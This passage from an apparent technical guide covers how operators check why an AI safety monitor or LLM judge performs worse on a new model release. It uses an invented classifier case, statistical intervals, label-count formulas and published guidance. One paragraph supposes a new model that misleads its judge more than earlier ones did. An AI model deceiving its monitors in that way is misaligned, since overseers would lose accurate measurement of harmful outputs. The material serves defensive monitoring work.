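Sometimes an operator needs an estimate before anyone has gold-labeled the new model's outputs. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues use the proxy's record on earlier occasions, which could be earlier experiments, time periods or, in this case, model releases. They treat the gap between the proxy's average and the true average as a random number with mean m and standard deviation γ, which differs from one occasion to the next. The past gaps provide estimates of m and γ. The adjusted 95% interval is

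(proxy average − m) ± 1.96 √(σ² + γ²)

where σ is the standard error of the proxy average.

Suppose that on the last five releases, a judge's reported violation rate differed from the gold-label rate by +2, −1, −4, +1 and −3 percentage points. The mean gap is −1. The variance of the gaps is 5.2, of which sampling error accounts for, say, 1, so γ² is 4.2. If a new model's true rate is 20% and the judge reports 16% with a standard error of half a point, the ordinary interval runs from 15% to 17% and misses the true rate. The adjusted interval runs from 12.9% to 21.1% and includes it. With only five past releases, the estimates of m and γ are rough, and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend repeatedly resampling the past occasions to allow for that.

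The adjustment needs only past averages and their standard errors, not the individual labels, and operators can apply it on top of importance weighting or prediction-powered inference. But its coverage guarantee holds only on average over many occasions, and only if the new gap comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage on every occasion if the gap can vary arbitrarily.

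A model that misleads the judge more than any earlier one did would violate that condition. When violations rose to 30.9% and the judge still reported 22%, the gap was −8.9 points, more than twice the largest in the record. The adjusted interval runs from 18.9% to 27.1%, which excludes the true rate. Gold labels for 200 random outputs of the new model would typically give an interval from about 24% to 37%, which is enough to show that the judge's 22% was too low.

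## A sequence of tests for a monitor that fails on a new model

When a monitor does worse on a new model, its operators can start with tests that need few or no new labels and collect more labels only if part of the drop remains unexplained. The seven tests below follow that order. Several causes can act at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

All seven tests use the same invented case. A company's classifier reads the first 512 tokens of each chatbot output and flags those that score above a threshold. The company set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of harmless outputs. At every release, the company runs the same prompts through the chatbot, and a judge labels the 3,500 outputs. The old model and the new one each produced 1,000 truly harmful outputs. The classifier caught 86% of the old model's harmful outputs but seems to catch only 42% of the new model's.

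The table shows what to expect if only one thing has gone wrong. Proxy-label error means the judge's labels have become less accurate while the classifier works as before.

| Test | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Proxy-label error | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check prompts, formatting, rubric and label source | Prompts, formatting or only the model changed | The rubric may have changed | The judge or its instructions may have changed | The first change found explains the whole drop |
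| 2. Re-score gold-labeled anchors | No change | No change, unless the rubric changed | Scores change if the judge changed | Stable anchors prove that labels on new outputs are right |
| 3. Compare ranking with operating point | Either can change | Either can change | Either can seem to change | A stable AUROC means stable detection |
| 4. Compare outputs matched on content | Similar error rates | Different error rates | A gap that disappears with gold labels | Any gap is concept drift |
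| 5. Reweight old errors to the new mix | Reweighted rate matches the new one | A difference remains | A difference remains until gold labels replace the judge's | The whole remainder is concept drift |
| 6. Retrain on new data alone and on both generations | Both classifiers recover | New-only recovers, joint often does worse | Recovery against the judge's labels only | Recovery shows which shift occurred |
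| 7. Refit on labeled new data | Signal remains | Signal usually remains, under a new rule | The classifier learns the judge's mistakes | Failure means the signal is gone |

### Checking the set-up and the judge

The operators first check whether anything besides the model differs between the two measurements. The prompts may differ, and a monitor can do worse on new questions even when the generator stays the same, as Singh and colleagues found with judges. The monitor may also have changed. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version of its detector that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

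Formatting is easy to overlook. Nakajima and Mizuno converted typography and markup to plain characters, which altered 46% of the AI rewrites but only 17% of the human abstracts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models can perform worse when the format of the reasoning changes. Some reward models score each step of a solution separately, and the models they score differ in how they divide their work into steps.

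In the invented case, the prompts, rubric and classifier are the same as before, but the company's software no longer removes the markup for headings and code blocks from the text. Removing the markup raises the detection rate from 42% to 48%, and the operators make the same correction in the live system.

The next test checks the judge on the company's 300 anchors, which are old outputs with gold labels (100 harmful and 200 harmless). The judge used to label all of them correctly. It still labels the harmful ones correctly but now labels 10 of the harmless ones harmful. Random variation is unlikely to produce ten changes in the same direction (p ≈ 0.002), and the operators discover that the judge's provider has installed a new version.

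This affects the detection rate because the judge also mislabels 125 of the new model's 2,500 harmless outputs (5%) as harmful. The classifier is right not to flag them, but each one counts as a miss. The classifier flagged 540 of the 1,125 outputs labeled harmful, or 48%. With the judge's old version restored, that becomes 540 of 1,000, or 54%.

Re-scoring 300 anchors costs less than 50 cents at Li's price for a strong judge, about $0.0016 per call. Operators should compare individual scores as well as averages. In one of Li's comparisons, a new judge version changed the average correctness score by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two versions gave the same score to only 70% of the items.

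Anchors can't show whether the old judge version is reliable on the new model's outputs. The operators therefore ask experts to label 200 of these outputs, chosen at random, and the restored judge's labels match theirs on 199.

### Ranking and threshold

With the old threshold, the classifier flags 10 of the new model's 2,500 harmless outputs, or 0.4%, compared with 1% before. Scores have fallen for both harmless and harmful outputs. Lowering the threshold until it flags 25 harmless outputs brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and raises the detection rate from 54% to 66%.

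The remaining 20-point loss comes from worse ranking. AUROC has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.97, but as with Duan's probes, a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large loss of detection.

The successful threshold change removes one source of error from the comparisons that follow, which use a 1% false-positive rate for each model. It doesn't show which kind of shift occurred, because both covariate shift and concept drift can lower scores.

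### Comparing matched outputs

The operators now compare harmful outputs from the old and new models, matched by topic, length and form. Using the same prompts isn't enough, because the new model often writes a program where the old one wrote instructions in prose. The operators take 150 sets of written instructions and 150 programs from each model. Experts who don't know which model produced each output confirm that it is harmful.

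The operators can match outputs too closely. If they also matched on phrasing, they would keep only the new outputs that read like old ones, and the comparison would not show a problem caused by the new model's phrasing.

| | Share of old harmful outputs | Missed, old | Share of new harmful outputs | Missed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 80% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Code | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
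| All harmful outputs | 100% | 14% | 100% | 34% |
| Matched sample, half of each | | 20% | | 30% |

In the matched sample, the classifier misses 60 of 300 old outputs and 90 of 300 new ones (p ≈ 0.005). The new model's larger share of code can't explain this gap, because both samples are half code. A finer difference between the samples could still explain it, as in the earlier example where long programs accounted for an apparent change in the error rate on code.

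Reweighting the old miss rates to the new mix gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%. The larger share of code therefore explains 10 of the 20 points, and the other 10 are unexplained. Changing the miss rates before the mix would give the same split, because the miss rate rose by 10 points for both kinds of output. The old test set contained only 200 harmful programs, so the unexplained part has a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points.

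### Retraining and refitting

The operators run the joint-fit test to find out whether one classifier can handle both models. The restored judge labels 10,000 more outputs from each model for training, and the operators keep the expert-labeled matched outputs out of the training data. All the classifiers have the same design.

| Training data | Old matched outputs caught | New matched outputs caught |
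|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80% | 70% |
| Original data and 10,000 more old outputs | 80% | 71% |
| 10,000 new outputs | 74% | 81% |
| 10,000 old and 10,000 new outputs | 80% | 80% |

The second row is a control to show that the recovery comes from the new model's outputs and not simply from more training. Recovery with new data alone would be consistent with either covariate shift or concept drift.

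The joint classifier's result is more informative. The classifier does about as well on each model's outputs as one trained only on that model, so the two sets of patterns are compatible. The unexplained 10 points therefore probably come from a covariate shift that the operators' two broad categories didn't capture, such as new ways of phrasing the same content. With 300 test outputs, each rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test could have missed a small conflict between the patterns.

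If the joint classifier had caught only 74% of each group, the operators would have had to rule out too little capacity and too few training examples as causes before concluding that the two sets of patterns conflict.

If the joint classifier restores the old miss rates for each kind of output, it will catch 76% of the new model's harmful outputs. It still misses 30% of harmful programs, and the operators want to know whether more training could help. Most of the programs it misses are long, and the harmful part comes after the 512th token.

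They refit the classifier on 400 labeled long programs from the new model, half of them harmful, and test it on another 200. Its AUROC is 0.54, which is within one standard error of chance. A second classifier, trained on the same labels but reading the whole program, reaches 0.93. So 400 labels were enough, and the first 512 tokens contain little or no sign of the harm. More retraining won't help with these programs unless the classifier can read more of each one.

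### How many labels the matched comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of labels that each generation needs to distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For rates of 20% and 30%, n is about 293. Distinguishing 20% from 25% takes about 1,094 labels per generation, because halving the difference roughly quadruples n.

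Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between two miss rates. If a share c of the outputs labeled harmful are actually harmless, and the classifier correctly leaves them all unflagged, a true miss rate p appears as (1 − c)p + c. With c at 10%, true miss rates of 20% and 30% appear as 28% and 37%, so a difference of 10 percentage points appears as 9.

The effect is stronger when operators compare error rates over harmful and harmless outputs together. A wrong label then makes a correct verdict count as an error and an incorrect one count as correct. If a share e of labels are wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured difference in error rates is 1 − 2e times the true difference.

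| Wrong labels | Visible miss rates | Labels per generation | Visible error rates, all outputs | Labels per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% and 30% | 293 | 20% and 30% | 293 |
| 10% | 28% and 37% | 424 | 26% and 34% | 514 |
| 20% | 36% and 44% | 587 | 32% and 38% | 991 |
| 30% | 44% and 51% | 798 | 38% and 42% | 2,353 |

These numbers depend on the labels being equally reliable for both generations. Suppose the old labels are all correct, but 10% of the new outputs labeled harmful are harmless. A classifier that misses 20% of harmful outputs from both models, and flags none of the mislabeled ones, will seem to miss 20% for the old model and 28% for the new one. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only make this false difference look more certain.

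Using several raters per output reduces the noise but can take more ratings in total. If raters make independent mistakes on 10% of outputs, the majority of three is wrong on 2.8%. The comparison over all outputs then needs about 341 outputs per generation, or 1,023 ratings, compared with 514 if each output is rated once. Majority labels are still better for estimating the error rate itself.

The expert time required also depends on how rare harmful outputs are, because only harmful outputs count toward a miss rate. In the company's test set, 29% of outputs are harmful, so experts would need to read about 1,025 random outputs per generation to find 293 harmful ones. At five minutes each, that takes about 171 hours for both generations. In live traffic with 1% harmful outputs, they would need to read about 29,300 per generation.

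If experts read only the outputs that the judge labels harmful, their work falls to about 300 outputs per generation, but they don't see any harmful outputs that the judge misses. Selecting the outputs that the classifier flags would be worse, because it would exclude the classifier's misses, which the operators want to count.

Matching also shrinks the sample, since only a fifth of the old model's harmful outputs are programs. A company that can still run its old model can use it to generate more programs, which is a good reason to keep the model available until the tests are finished.

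### Published guidance on revalidation

No settled standard exists for this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes best practices and validated methods as nascent, and lists how often to monitor as an open question.

Several sources recommend checks whenever a model is released or changed. Nakajima and Mizuno advise retesting a detector at every model release, on earlier models as well as the new one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking a judge against human labels whenever its provider updates the model. Duan recommends a full check after any fine-tuning and a spot check after quantization. This timing fits the evidence, since the largest failures of text detectors came at particular releases. But a company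 may not hear about every change to a judge it rents, so regular anchor checks are also useful between releases.

A company with many probes may be unable to test them all at once. Duan used predictions to choose which 30% of probes to check first, and this found up to 38 percentage points more of the large failures than simpler selection methods did. Duan recommends using the predictions only to order the checks, not to declare any probe safe.

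Dolin and colleagues propose a different order for clinical prediction models. They test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen, then which patients are affected, and then collect labels and recalibrate. This order makes sense when nobody knows whether anything has changed, but after a model release the first test will almost always find a difference, so it adds little. Their order also has no separate step for checking the labels, which accounted for 6 of the 44 lost points in the invented case. They do require deciding beforehand how large a drop matters, which would improve the sequence here because that size determines how many labels to collect.

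*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) gives evaluators advice that is closer to the first two tests. It recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model version, validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and documenting each change. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards, so applying its advice to safety monitors goes beyond its stated scope. The sample that humans judge also has to include the new model's outputs.

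*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests choosing the acceptable level of agreement in advance, for example a correlation above 0.7 for continuous scores. This prevents operators from adjusting the limit to fit the result. But correlation is a weak test, because a judge that adds the same amount to every score keeps a perfect correlation with its old scores. In the invented case, the changed judge's yes-or-no labels still have a correlation of 0.93 with the gold labels on the anchors.

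In the recommendation system described in the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), experts label recent outputs at major version updates, and the developers fine-tune the judge if it has become much worse. Fine-tuning may repair the judge without showing why it failed, and the effort is wasted if the problem was stray markup.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check of about 300 explanations, with at least three raters for each. The developers divide the sample by the judge's verdict and include extra explanations for newer catalog items. If the judge drifts, they retune it, review the new rubric by hand before using it, and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. The judge stayed within the range of human raters throughout a large online trial, so they never had to retune it.

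A weekly sample of 300 explanations is about the right size to detect a rise in the overall error rate from 20% to 30% between two weeks, but it is too small to detect the same rise within one type of decision. If each of the three types supplied 100 explanations a week, a comparison of two weeks would detect the rise only about 37% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developers would need to combine about three weeks of labels on each side of the comparison.
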